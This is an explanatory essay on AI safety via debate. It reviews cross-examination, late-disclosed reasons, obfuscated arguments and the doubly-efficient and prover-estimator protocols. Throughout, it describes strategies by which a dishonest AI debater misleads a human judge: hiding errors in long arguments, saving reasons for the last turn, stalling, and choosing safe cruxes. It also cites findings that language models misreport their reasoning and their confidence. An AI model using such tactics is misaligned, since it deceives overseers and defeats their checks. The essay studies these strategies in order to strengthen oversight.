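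In the discussion, a member of the team suggested defining the meaning of a debater's question in the same way, by asking a snapshot of the debater taken when it wrote the question. This is harder to apply to the main question of the debate, which comes from a human. It isn't clear whether the meaning of that question should include things the human didn't know when asking it.

Letting the attacker choose which answer to show also creates a risk for honest defenders. Suppose an honest defender's copies misread a question 5% of the time. If the attacker asks ten copies, it has about a 40% chance of getting at least one wrong answer to show the judge. The judge could more easily recognise such an error if the attacker also had to report how many copies it asked and what the others answered.

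The team reported that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, but gave no success rate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a different protocol, in which one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a single wrong step.

### The claimed gain from PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues also claim that cross-examination greatly increases the range of questions debate can answer in theory. Ordinary debate with perfect play can answer questions in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question, though the computer may need an extremely long time.

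Ordinary debate can't go beyond this class, because a computer could work out who wins by searching all the possible debates one at a time. It can reuse the same memory for each debate, so it needs only about enough to hold one transcript, which has to be short enough for the judge to read.

They claim that debate with cross-examination can answer questions in NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The solution itself may be exponentially long. For a 100-bit question, it might have 2¹⁰⁰ bits, or about 10³⁰. Nobody could read it, but a debater could commit itself to one by being ready to answer a question about any bit. Its opponent would then have to find a few bits that break the rules and show them to the judge.

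NEXP contains all of PSPACE, and complexity theorists believe, but haven't proved, that it is larger. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) repeats the claim that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, and the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda lists cross-examination among alternative debate protocols.

### Finding one wrong step in an exponentially long computation

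Barnes and colleagues explain the gain with a computation that takes 2ⁿ steps. The computer's state at each step includes its entire memory and is too large for the judge to read. The defender falsely claims that the computation ends in state C.

If the states were small, the attacker could find the error by repeated halving, as in the prime-counting game. The defender would have to name the state B halfway between the starting state A and the claimed final state C. Since C is wrong, either A doesn't lead to B or B doesn't lead to C, and the attacker would challenge the faulty half. With n = 100, the computation would have about 10³⁰ steps, but the debate would need only 100 rounds.

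When the states are too large to write down, the defender can describe B only vaguely. In the first round, the attacker can deal with this by asking about one bit. A leads to one particular midpoint state. Suppose that C could have come from only one midpoint state, which must be different because C is wrong. The attacker finds a bit on which the two states differ and asks the defender for its value in B. If the answer matches the state that really follows from A, B can't lead to C, so the attacker challenges the second half. If not, it challenges the first half. (Barnes and colleagues' text gives the two halves the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

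This method stops working in later rounds, when the defender's descriptions of the start, the midpoint and the end are all vague. Exponentially many midpoints may fit some version of the start, and exponentially many may fit some version of the end, even though no midpoint fits both. The defender can avoid committing to one meaning, and the attacker can't find which half contains the error with any reasonable number of questions.

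With cross-examination, the attacker can question copies of the defender as it was at the start of the debate. It might ask for the 17th bit of the state after a million steps. The copies have no information about which half of the computation is in dispute, so their answers can't depend on it. Suppose that for every bit at every step, they give one particular answer more than half the time. These usual answers make up a complete but unwritten account of the computation.

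The attacker can now argue as if the defender had published this account. Since the account ends in the wrong state, it must contain a wrong step, and each time the account is split, the attacker chooses the half that contains that step. When only one step remains, the judge has to read only the few bits that the step changes or depends on.

If the defender gives the same bits as its earlier copies, the judge can see that the step breaks the computer's rules. If it changes any bit, the attacker asks the earlier copies for that bit until one gives the usual answer, then shows the judge that this answer contradicts the defender's. Each copy gives the usual answer more than half the time, so the chance that ten in a row fail to give it is less than one in a thousand.

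### Can the debaters predict each other?

The attacker can't ask about 10³⁰ states, so to tell which half of the defender's account contains the wrong step, it must already know what the defender's copies would answer. Barnes and colleagues assume it does, because both debaters are copies of the same model and each knows everything the other knows. They also assume that if the defender's answers vary, the attacker knows how likely each answer is.

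One reader objected that two copies of the same person don't necessarily know the same things. If they raced to solve different puzzles, each would concentrate on their own, even if they could see both puzzles and each other's thoughts. A debater may likewise spend its effort on its own case. A respondent answered that the debaters could share the model's internal activity as well as its trained parameters, so that a single model would in effect produce both sides. The respondent was also less uncertain about details like this than about whether anything in this general direction would work.

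The theoretical result also assumes optimal play. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* defines a proposal as "accessing" a complexity class if a human with limited time can follow a strategy under which an optimal model answers every question in the class correctly. The human need not be able to check the answers, but must trust that training has produced an optimal model.

In the discussion of that article, one reader argued that we can learn little about real systems from such results, because they describe optimal debaters. If we can't build machines that solve problems outside P (the problems computers can solve in polynomial time), we can't build those debaters, and an argument about how they behave wouldn't show that the ones we can build are safe.

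Another reader replied that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful. Engineers have more confidence in a training method if they can prove that it would find the best policy given unlimited resources, which they never have. But this reader also thought that complexity classes describe people poorly. A person can solve small examples of a problem that is hard in general, yet can't multiply a trillion numbers together, which counts as an easy problem. Complexity classes describe how a problem's difficulty grows with its size, while people have a fixed amount of time and attention.

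The claimed gain is therefore some reason to think that cross-examination addresses a real weakness of ordinary debate. But we can't infer from it how often a real attacker would choose the right question, or whether a real judge would understand the answers.

### Trying it with people

Nobody can restore an earlier copy of a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues proposed substitutes. One relies on good faith. If the defender answers a question in a way the attacker didn't expect, the debate returns to the round the question was about. The defender confirms its answer, and the debate continues from there. This should give the same result as making the defender commit in advance, but a losing debater could avoid defeat by repeatedly returning to earlier rounds.

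Another proposal, which the team hadn't tested, uses two teams of two. The attacker and the defender each have a partner who leaves the room before the debate. While they argue, the debaters can write notes explaining what they mean, which both of them can see but the judge can't. If the attacker thinks the defender has changed its meaning, it can issue a challenge:

1. The defender's partner reads the debate and the notes up to the disputed statement and answers the attacker's question about it.
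2. The attacker's partner reads the whole debate so far and sees both answers, without knowing who gave which.
3. The attacker's partner guesses which answer came from the defender's partner. If the guess is right, the attacker's team wins.

If the defender has changed its meaning to suit the later debate, its answer should look different from its partner's, and the attacker's partner should guess correctly more than half the time.

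Readers found several problems with this. The attacker's partner has a 50% chance of guessing correctly even if the answers reveal nothing. An attacker with only a 10% chance of winning the debate would therefore do better to challenge an honest answer, even if a wrong guess means losing. The rules could cancel the challenge when the two answers are identical, but an attacker could still make a challenge to let its partner read the debate. If the rules allowed only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team might use it early so that the honest team couldn't. The defender's partner might also predict how the debate would go and give the same convenient answer as the defender.

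One reader suggested replacing the guess with a rule that a defender loses if its answer to a yes-or-no question differs from its partner's. The attacker could then no longer win by luck against a team whose members reliably agreed.

### Making honest copies disagree

The reader who proposed this rule pointed out that an attacker could still win unfairly by asking an obscure question unrelated to the debate, such as a more sophisticated version of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. If an honest person says yes to such a question 70% of the time, and the two partners answer independently, they will disagree 42% of the time. A judge could refuse to count irrelevant questions, but would have to know enough about the subject to recognise them.

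Requiring a yes or a no also makes some kinds of cheating harder to detect. Suppose one player thinks of a word and another asks questions to guess it. The first player can cheat by having no word in mind and choosing answers that keep as many words as possible in play. If a partner had to name the word from the first player's notes, the partner could do so reliably only if the word was there. But if the partner were asked only whether the notes contained a word, a partner who knew about the trick could say yes, which would match the first player's answer.

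If the partners can answer in their own words, someone has to decide whether their answers agree. One might say "dog" and the other "canine", which usually mean the same thing. But "canine" can also refer to a wolf, and the difference could matter in a debate about which animals people may keep as pets. In the version with guessing, the attacker's partner deals with this indirectly, since a difference that doesn't matter gives no clue about who gave which answer. Without the guess, the attacker again needs a bridging premise, and the judge has to decide whether to accept it.

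Two partners could also agree in advance to say yes to everything. Reversing the questions at random makes this much less effective. One participant in the discussion added that an attacker who suspected this could word its question so that a yes helped its own argument.

### A game that may have no stable solution

Barnes and colleagues thought that the game with cross-examination might have no equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither side has a reason to change). A dishonest defender benefits if its answers match those of its copies, because the attacker then can't show the judge a contradiction. It also benefits if the attacker can't predict those answers, which is hard to ensure because the attacker is another copy of the same model.

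They illustrate the problem with a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of one another. The members of a team must make the same move or they lose, and they can't coordinate without the other team knowing. If one team always plays rock, the other can play paper, and the first team should then change to scissors. A single player could avoid this by choosing at random. But if both members of a team choose at random, they make different moves two thirds of the time and lose, so they would do better to settle on one move, which the other team can predict.

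Whether this game has an equilibrium depends on whether teammates can change strategy separately. If each of the four players chooses independently, it is an equilibrium for all of them to choose at random, because no player can do better by changing alone. But if both members of a team follow the same policy, as copies of a trained model would, any change in the policy changes how both play. A team can then always do better by changing its policy, so there is no equilibrium.

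Training could have the same difficulty. The defender might learn one consistent story, then switch to another once the attacker learns to refute it, without either becoming more honest. But the rock-paper-scissors game has no honest move, while a debater with a true thesis may be able to give its copies' answers openly and still win. Whether honesty gives a large enough advantage to stop the cycle depends on whether the attacker can find the errors in a dishonest defender's story and the judge can recognise them.

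## What if the defender gives its real reasons only at the end?

Cross-examination lets an attacker hold a defender to what it meant by its earlier statements. It is less useful against reasons the defender hasn't mentioned, because the attacker doesn't know to ask about them.

Suppose the attacker in the code example has obtained all four premises and stated its derivation. The defender then uses its last turn to reply that the shop's gateway, a program that handles every request before the function does, already rejects any file name outside the customer's own folder. The attacker has no turns left, and the judge has to decide whether to believe the defender's claim.

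### Why late reasons damage this kind of attack

A late reason is unlikely to weaken an attack that relies on a checkable fact. If 91 is 7 times 13, it isn't prime, whatever the defender adds afterwards. But an attacker arguing by contradiction chooses its premises to suit what the defender has said so far, so a late reason can undermine its argument.

A reason given late can call into question a premise the defender has already accepted. The code defender now says that functions must validate user input only when nothing has checked it earlier. If the attacker had known about the gateway, it could have included that condition in its question.

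A late reason can also add support for the thesis without affecting any of the premises. The judge then has more reason to doubt the premises rather than the thesis. A judge who began 90% sure of the thesis and 95% sure of each of five premises saw a 33% chance that the thesis was false after the contradiction. If a new reason had made this judge 99% sure of the thesis at the start, that chance would have been only 4%.

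### Six reasons and twenty questions

Suppose the defender has six reasons for its thesis, each sufficient on its own. The attacker needs four questions to refute each reason and may ask twenty in all. If the defender gives its reasons one at a time, the attacker uses all its questions on the first five and has none left when the defender gives the sixth.

If the attacker heard all six reasons at the start, it wouldn't get more questions, but it could use them better. It could spend no questions on the least plausible reason and leave that one to the judge. It might also notice that two of the reasons depend on the same premise and refute both with the same four questions, so that twenty questions would cover all six.

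After five bad reasons, the judge might expect the sixth to be bad too. This is sensible if the defender gave its reasons in no particular order, but not if it saved the best one for last.

Four questions per reason may be too few. One reader of *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, observed that explaining why a misleading argument is wrong often takes longer than making the argument.

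### Saving the best reason

A defender may hold back its best reason on purpose. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed a simplified game in which doing so can help even though neither debater lies. The correct answer is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of the many facts about the world. In each of N rounds, each debater reveals one true fact. The judge updates correctly on what it hears but can take in only 2N facts. A debater scores well if the judge's final estimate is closer to its own answer than to its opponent's.

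A debater never does worse by speaking second than by speaking first, because it can choose its fact after seeing its opponent's. Kovařík and Carey add that a debater can get away with much bolder claims when it knows that no reply can follow. They suggest reversing the order of speaking as a simple check. If the debaters' scores change a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth.

Their game also has a version of the budget problem. If the answer depends on at most N facts, either debater can reveal all of them alone, and the debate reaches the truth. With N + 1 facts, it can fail completely. Suppose the question is whether an even number of the statements on a list are true, and each statement is as likely to be true as false. While even one statement remains hidden, the judge can't be right more than 50% of the time. A debater who benefits from this can keep one hidden by using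 its turns on irrelevant facts.

A debater can also stall by revealing a fact that looks damaging until the opponent uses a round to reveal another fact that cancels it. In a harsher version, the opponent needs several facts to cancel one. A code defender could do something similar by giving five weak reasons, which would use up all twenty of the attacker's questions.

A debater gains nothing by holding back a fact if the facts are independent pieces of evidence, such as questionnaire answers from people who have never met. Each fact then adds the same amount to one side's case whatever the judge has already heard, so the order doesn't matter. If the debaters also give their strongest evidence first, the judge can stop as soon as the debater who is behind can no longer catch up. The parts of a refutation by contradiction are not independent. The gateway, for example, matters so much because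 of what the defender has already granted about validation.

### Reasons that only come out under questioning

A defender can also disclose a reason late without planning to. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues describe, a debater has 250 characters for a claim and the two to four claims that support it. The next round follows only one objection, so the debater never gets to give its reasons for most of the other claims.

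If every claim rested on four others, three levels of argument below the thesis would contain 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 claims. If the debate followed one claim down at each level, the judge would see only 12 of them. So the judge can't infer much when a reason is missing from the opening statement. The code defender may have left out the gateway for lack of room, or because nobody had asked about it.

The attacker may be partly to blame for the delay, because an honest defender that can't see where the questions are leading doesn't know which of its unstated reasons will matter.

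### Reasons the defender doesn't know about

Sometimes the defender gives a reason that had nothing to do with how it reached its answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes people doing this in his 2008 essay *Is That Your True Rejection?* People who rejected his ideas about superintelligence often said it was because he had no PhD, but he doubted that getting one would change their minds. He thought the ideas had struck them as strange straight away, and that they had looked for a justification only when somebody asked for one. He uses "true rejection" to mean whatever actually caused someone to reject an idea, which may not be the best argument against it.

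*Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly observes that arguments rarely depend on a false fact, and that most people who have to give one up happily keep arguing on other grounds. The author once took part in a panel on why people disagree about the risks of AI. The closest the panel came to an answer was that some people put a lot of weight on a theoretical argument, while others distrust such arguments and expect things to change slowly. An attacker questioning either side might find no contradiction, because the two sides disagree about how to weigh the evidence.

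Language models also give reasons that don't match how they reached an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. In cases where the model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

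In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, its reply described carrying the 1, as taught in school. An attacker could prove this explanation false, but that wouldn't make the answer wrong.

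These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may report their reasons more accurately. Models may also report their confidence poorly. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence as low, medium or high, converted the ratings to 25%, 50% and 75%, and measured the average squared error. A model that always claimed high confidence would score 0.06 when it was right and 0.56 when it was wrong. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 and 0.54, so it must have claimed high confidence nearly every time. This suggests that simply asking a defender how much it believes something may not help the attacker.

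A defender that makes up its reasons afterwards isn't limited to six. If the attacker refutes the sixth, the defender can look for a seventh. It can do this honestly, and its thesis may still be true. But a string of failed reasons gives the judge some evidence against the thesis, because a defender with a true thesis could often have found a good reason.

### Who frames the question

The first speaker can gain an advantage by deciding how to divide up the problem. Suppose the code defender opens by saying that a change is safe if it passes its tests, doesn't slow the website down and can be undone quickly. It then says that this change meets all three conditions, which is true. If the attacker spends its turns arguing that these are the wrong conditions, the judge hears a debate about the defender's list and very little about private files.

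The OpenAI team saw this kind of misleading breakdown in its 2019 debates. Barnes and colleagues also mention AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's worry that attacking a case and defending one are unequal tasks, as they are known to be in policy debate, a competitive form of debating. The team also worried that speaking first or last might give an advantage.

Because of these concerns, it had both debaters open at the same time, each with its own case. In the code example, the attacker would have to write its opening before seeing the defender's. It could say that the change is unsafe if one customer can read another's invoices. The judge would see two ways of dividing up the problem and could ask which one leaves something out.

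Simultaneous openings remove the advantage of framing the question first, but they don't stop a debater from giving a new reason later. A debater that expects to lose may have a strong incentive to do this.

### When a losing debater gains by arguing on

In the comments on his essay, Demski discussed this incentive at length with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Demski was concerned about debates in which the judge names one winner at the end. A debater that concedes is sure to lose. If it can say something convincing instead, the other debater has to answer, and the lead may keep changing until one of them has the last word. Continuing to argue might then give the losing side an even chance of winning.

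Demski proposed scoring each turn separately. A debater gains 1 point for a reply that seems decisive, and the opponent loses 2. Conceding scores nothing. In his example, someone who found a $100 bill asks what to do with it. One AI suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking donuts to work. The first replies that a friend would look after the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. The second then concedes.

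The 2-point penalty is meant to make conceding better than lying. Suppose a lie would convince the judge for now, and the opponent would certainly expose it on the next turn unless the debate ended first, which has a 10% chance of happening. If the penalty were 1 point, the lie would be worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points on average, which is better than conceding. With a 2-point penalty, it is worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8.

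Shah replied that it doesn't matter if a dishonest debater keeps arguing, as long as it still loses. It will lose if arguments terminate, meaning that an honest debater eventually makes a statement to which there is no convincing dishonest reply, and if the debate is long enough to reach that statement. Under those conditions, honesty is the only equilibrium. But if every statement, honest or not, has a convincing reply, nothing in the game distinguishes honest debaters from dishonest ones. Shah argued that no scoring rule based on the judge's opinions could then make honesty the only equilibrium.

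He also found a problem with Demski's scoring. The first debater could open with a lie, and the second might concede for fear of losing 2 points. The second debater would gain 1 point by exposing the lie, but would lose 2r points on average if the liar had a probability r of finding a convincing reply. It should therefore expose the lie only if r is below 50%. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem.

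They also discussed whether a debater must answer its opponent's argument at all. Shah had given a proof that an honest first player wins a debate of unlimited length if a finite tree of claims supports its answer. The opponent has to dispute one of the claims, then one of those supporting it, until they reach something the judge can check. Demski replied with an example in which the opponent avoids the tree:

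- Player 1 says that 2 + 2 is 4 and breaks the sum into smaller steps.
- Player 2 says that it is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less.
- Player 1 asks which of its steps is wrong. Player 2 says it doesn't know, but that its own argument shows there must be a mistake somewhere.

If the debate then follows player 2's argument, player 2 can keep breaking it into further claims and never reach the false one. Demski accepted Shah's proof for debates that must follow player 1's claims. He also accepted it for endless debates in which players must answer questions, for example because the judge assumes that anyone who repeatedly dodges is lying. Shah suggested exploring both players' arguments in parallel, which would take twice the work.

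An argument can also end too late to be useful. One reader imagined a debate in which each speech is twice as long as the one before. Each speaker grants that the opponent is right in most cases, then describes a special situation where the point doesn't apply. If the first speech takes 10 minutes, the first six take ten and a half hours in total.

By the end, Demski had conceded that his scoring would help only under strange assumptions that would make debate look doomed anyway. Shah had conceded that he was wrong to claim at first that Demski's assumptions imply every correct answer rests on a tree of claims that people can check. They still disagreed about whether some honest arguments have no convincing reply. Shah thought debate needs such arguments to exist, while Demski preferred to assume that a clever enough opponent can find a convincing reply to anything. They agreed that debate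 might still produce honest debaters in practice if misleading replies are harder to find than honest ones during training. Demski added that it would be hard to be confident of this, and that the discussion had left him with somewhat less faith in debate.

When the defender gives a reason late, an extra turn for the attacker may settle the dispute if the debaters are getting closer to a claim the judge can check, such as what the gateway does with a particular file name. Otherwise, it only changes who speaks last.

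### Full cases and closing rounds

The rules could make both debaters submit all their reasons before either sees the other's case. A defender could then no longer save its best reason for the end. But a complete case may not fit into 250 characters, and a longer one that the opponent is allowed to quote gives everyone more to read. The defender also can't list reasons it hasn't thought of yet.

A defender that has to disclose everything may also disclose too much. If each reason takes four questions to refute, forty reasons would take 160. The rules could limit the number of reasons or give the attacker four questions for each one. Under the second rule, a defender with six reasons would face 24 questions, enough to test them all, but the judge would have to follow a longer debate.

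Another remedy is to ban new reasons in the last round. The judge would have to decide what counts as new. Kovařík and Carey point out that a program can stop debaters from repeating the same words, but only a judge can stop them from rephrasing an old point. The code defender could claim that the gateway is not a new reason, only a clarification of what it meant by "must validate".

The ban could also prevent an honest defender from giving a good answer if the attacker doesn't state its derivation until just before the last round. So the attacker should have to state its derivation earlier. The defender would then reply with any reasons it had left out, the attacker would question it about them, and both would close without adding anything new. This gives a late but honest reason a fair test, as long as the attacker has enough questions left.

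### Asking what would change the defender's answer

The attacker could skip most of its questions if it knew which reason mattered. A *crux* is a point in a disagreement that would change somebody's answer if it were settled. If the defender truthfully says that refuting its sixth reason would make it give up the thesis, that reason is a crux, and the attacker needs four questions instead of twenty-four.

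The rival to debate proposed in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, called Disagreement Resolution, relies on cruxes. It works as follows:

1. Two AI consultants answer a question separately. The protocol is for cases where they disagree.
2. Each reads the other's answer and reasoning and looks for the crux, which can be a disputed premise, a step in the reasoning or a smaller question.
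3. Each reconsiders how likely its answer is to be right, then keeps it or adopts the other's.
4. Each writes out its reasoning for the answer it now holds.
5. They repeat this until they agree, or for at most five turns in the experiments. The judge then makes the final decision.

The researchers' instructions to the models are looser than this description. Each consultant must identify "every concrete conflict" and say who has the stronger argument on each, but it doesn't have to say which conflict, if settled the other way, would change its answer. A consultant could concede four of five conflicts to its opponent and keep its answer without identifying a crux in the stricter sense.

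In the debates the researchers ran for comparison, neither side could change its answer. If an attacker asks such a debater what would change its answer, the truthful reply is "nothing". Naming its weakest point would only tell the attacker what to attack. The debater does better to name a point it can easily defend, or one that would take the attacker many questions to refute.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and to pick the correct intermediate result from a list. Claude Sonnet 4 defends 3/7 and gives a full solution, (3 + 3/7) × 7. GPT-4o has to defend 6, which is 3 + 3. Sonnet repeatedly points out that GPT-4o hasn't shown how to get from 6 to 24, and GPT-4o never addresses this central objection. It says that 6 is simpler and avoids fractions, and the only calculation it offers is 3 × 7 + 3, which uses only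 three of the four numbers and doesn't include 6. In the last two rounds it grants that Sonnet's solution is valid but still argues for 6. The judge chooses correctly, but the debate spends five rounds on a point that GPT-4o could have conceded in the second.

In the original debate game, a debater that switches answers loses. A reader of *AI safety via debate* asked what should happen if a debater honestly changes its mind after thinking longer. A win-or-lose reward gives the debater an incentive to hide the change.

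Disagreement Resolution lets consultants concede and tells them to look for the truth together. The paper reports that this helps weak judges, but it assumes the models follow their instructions. Letting consultants concede also creates a risk that the one with the right answer adopts the wrong one. The two then agree on a falsehood, which the paper calls an "agreement trap", and nobody is left to point out the error to the judge.

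A debate could instead have the defender name one claim as the crux and lose if the attacker refutes it. The 2019 rules contain something similar. A debater may challenge an objection or concede it, and a conceded objection becomes part of the debater's argument. If the next round takes up a challenged objection, the rest of the debate depends on it. The debater has to decide which objections to challenge, but it doesn't have to know or reveal why it believes its answer. The team hadn't settled how to choose between several challenged objections, so in its tests it let the dishonest debater choose, as a precaution.

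A defender that can choose its own binding crux will look for a safe one. The code defender could choose the claim that the change passed all its tests, which the attacker can't refute because it is true. The attacker therefore also needs the right to dispute whether the thesis follows from the crux. Here, it would argue that a change can pass every test and still let one customer read another's invoices.

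## What if the defender's error cannot be found?

An attacker needs some idea of where the defender went wrong before it can ask a damaging question. In the prime-counting game, Bob could tell which half of the range Alice had miscounted. But an attacker can know that a thesis is false without knowing which supporting claim to question.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could often gain an advantage by building an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. As far as they could tell, a debater could build one for every physics question the OpenAI team was studying, and they had no remedy.

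### One false claim among a million

One of their examples uses only logic. Suppose the defender's thesis is F, and both debaters know that F is false. The defender picks three other claims, A, B and C, which have nothing to do with one another and which neither debater can settle. Each is as likely to be true as false. The defender argues that A is true and that A implies F, and supports these two statements with four further claims:

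1. B implies A.
2. If B implies A, then A is true.
3. C implies that A implies F.
4. If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F.

Claims 1 and 2 entail A, claims 3 and 4 entail that A implies F, and all four together entail F. In logic, "X implies Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so we can work out where the error lies in each case:

| Is A true? | What else matters | The false claim |
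|---|---|---|
| Yes | C is true | 3 |
| Yes | C is false | 4 |
| No | B is true | 1 |
| No | B is false | 2 |

Exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. If the attacker has to choose one to challenge, it will be right one time in four. The defender can also keep splitting every claim in the same way. After 20 rounds there are more than a million claims, and still only one is false.

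Looking for contradictions doesn't help the attacker here. All four claims would be true if A and F were true, so the defender can accept them all and stay consistent. Separate copies of the defender can also give the same answers. The defender doesn't have to hide the error, because it doesn't know where the error is either.

The method is less exact in ordinary language. The defender looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if the thesis is true, but has about a 50% chance of being true if the thesis is false. The defender argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the thesis, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the defender either is defending something true or has collected enough substantial falsehoods to make the thesis easy to defend.

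### Why the judge can't just reject long arguments

If the judge ruled against a defender whenever its argument was long and the attacker insisted that it contained an error, a dishonest attacker could defeat a correct argument. Whether or not the argument is correct, the judge sees a complicated argument, a defender who says that errors are unlikely, and an attacker who says that there is probably one but can't point to it. If the judge checks a claim at random, it will almost certainly be true in either case.

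Honest arguments in the team's debates were long enough for this to matter. Barnes and Christiano show two of them with less than half of each argument expanded, and each contains about 30 claims. The largest disagreement about any bottom-level claim was between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought that level of confidence was probably too much to ask of a judge.

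One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether its opponent's argument was of this suspicious kind. A member of the team agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the evidence might be hard to present. An experienced physicist may feel that one approach will become messy and another will stay clean, but be unable to justify this to a layperson. The reader also asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors. The team hadn't tested this systematically, so we don't know how many of the team's physics arguments would have defeated a new attacker.

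Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking it at random would expose an error. Random checks can do this if the argument is short, or if it would take many errors to make its conclusion false.

### Writing out the whole case in advance

Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full cases before the debate, in language the judge can understand, and read each other's. During the debate, each could quote short passages from the other's case. An honest debater would look for a contradiction or an unsupported statement. If it quoted a statement as unsupported, the opponent would have to quote the sentences that support it.

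In another of Barnes and Christiano's examples, the question is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has any prime factors other than itself. The attacker can run a mathematical test that shows it does, without finding them. The defender picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. The attacker knows that at least one of these claims is false. But if it could reliably tell which, for any X, it could find the factors by repeatedly halving the search range, and nobody knows how to factor such a number efficiently.

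A write-up prepared in advance would expose this defender. To support its claims by trying possible factors one at a time, it would have to rule out about 10³⁰⁸ numbers, too many for anyone to write down. The attacker could quote "there is no factor below X" and ask for the sentences that support it. The attacker could write out its own case, which is the test and a short proof that the test works. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge even without a write-up, because the two arguments look so different.

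The proposal also helps with the logic example. The defender would have to continue until every claim rested on something the judge could check. If nobody can settle A, B or C, the defender can't do that, and the attacker can point to the missing support.

A member of the team agreed that the proposal works and said it was close to how they imagined running debates in practice. But it works only when the whole argument is short enough to write down. The original hope was that debaters could explore a small part of an enormous argument and show that the rest could be trusted. Using written cases reduces the questions debate can answer from those in PSPACE to those in MA, the class in which a checker that may use random numbers can quickly verify a written proof.

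This is a loss, because an honest defender may be right without having an argument of that length. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't write an argument for it in a reasonable time that a layperson could check. The expert may rely on concepts that took years to learn, or on experience of what usually works.

### Stopping the defender at a wrong step

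Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, developed a protocol that resembles the write-up proposal and proved that it works under stated conditions. In its simplest form, the defender's argument is a computation whose steps the judge could check one by one:

1. The defender writes out every step.
2. The attacker names one step that it says is wrong, and the earlier steps it depends on.
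3. The judge reads only those steps. If the disputed step is right, the defender wins. If not, the attacker wins.

The attacker can always find an error by working through the steps itself, so it needs little more computation than the original task takes. This holds even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. This kind of debate is called "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge can work efficiently.

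Many steps depend on human judgement, though, and people disagree. The paper gives the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. For each study, the defender has to decide whether it has a clear methodological flaw. A second version of the protocol handles such steps with probabilities:

1. The defender states how likely a human rater is to find a flaw in the study, say 75%.
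2. The debaters generate a random number. A copy of each debater contributes to it, so neither side can control the result. The number decides whether this study counts as flawed, with the probability the defender stated.
3. The attacker either lets the step stand or stops the debate.
4. If the attacker stops the debate, human raters judge that one study. The defender wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%, and loses otherwise.
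5. If the attacker never stops the debate, the result of the last step is the answer.

This version works only if small errors in the judgements can't change the final answer much. An average over many people's answers meets this condition, but checking whether an odd number of them said yes doesn't, because one wrong answer reverses the result. The paper measures this sensitivity with a number K. If every probability changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times that amount.

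The judge's work doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be large. With K = 1, the proof requires the defender's estimate to be within 1/600 of the raters' average and requires the judge to collect about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A practical version would have to be much less exact.

The protocol also requires the defender to write out everything. In the code example, the defender would have to explain why every part of the change works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In the prime-counting game, Alice only had to explain the half of the range that Bob chose. Doubly-efficient debate requires the extra work so that the attacker can always find the error.

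### Putting a probability on every claim

The rules can also help the attacker by letting it say that there is an error without saying where. The OpenAI team's 2020 rules already let debaters answer with probabilities. If two claims can't both be true, an honest debater could say that the first has a 50% chance of being true, and that the second has no chance if the first is true.

This made scoring harder. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and an honest debater says 98% while a dishonest one says 99.99%. A judge who prefers whichever debater gave the actual outcome the higher probability will choose the dishonest one 98% of the time. So the team used a scoring rule under which a debater does best, on average, by stating the probability it really assigns to the claim.

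Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went further and made probabilities the attacker's only task. The defender is the "prover" and the attacker the "estimator". The debate follows one branch of the argument at a time:

1. The defender states its answer, and the attacker estimates how likely the thesis is to be true.
2. The defender breaks the thesis into sub-claims.
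3. The attacker estimates how likely they are to be true, separately and in combination.
4. If these estimates imply a different probability for the thesis from the one the attacker gave before, the defender can gain points by having predicted the direction of the difference. It loses points if it predicted the wrong direction.
5. The defender picks a sub-claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that sub-claim down in turn.
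6. At the bottom, the judge settles a single small claim, and the score depends on how far the attacker's probability was from the judge's answer.

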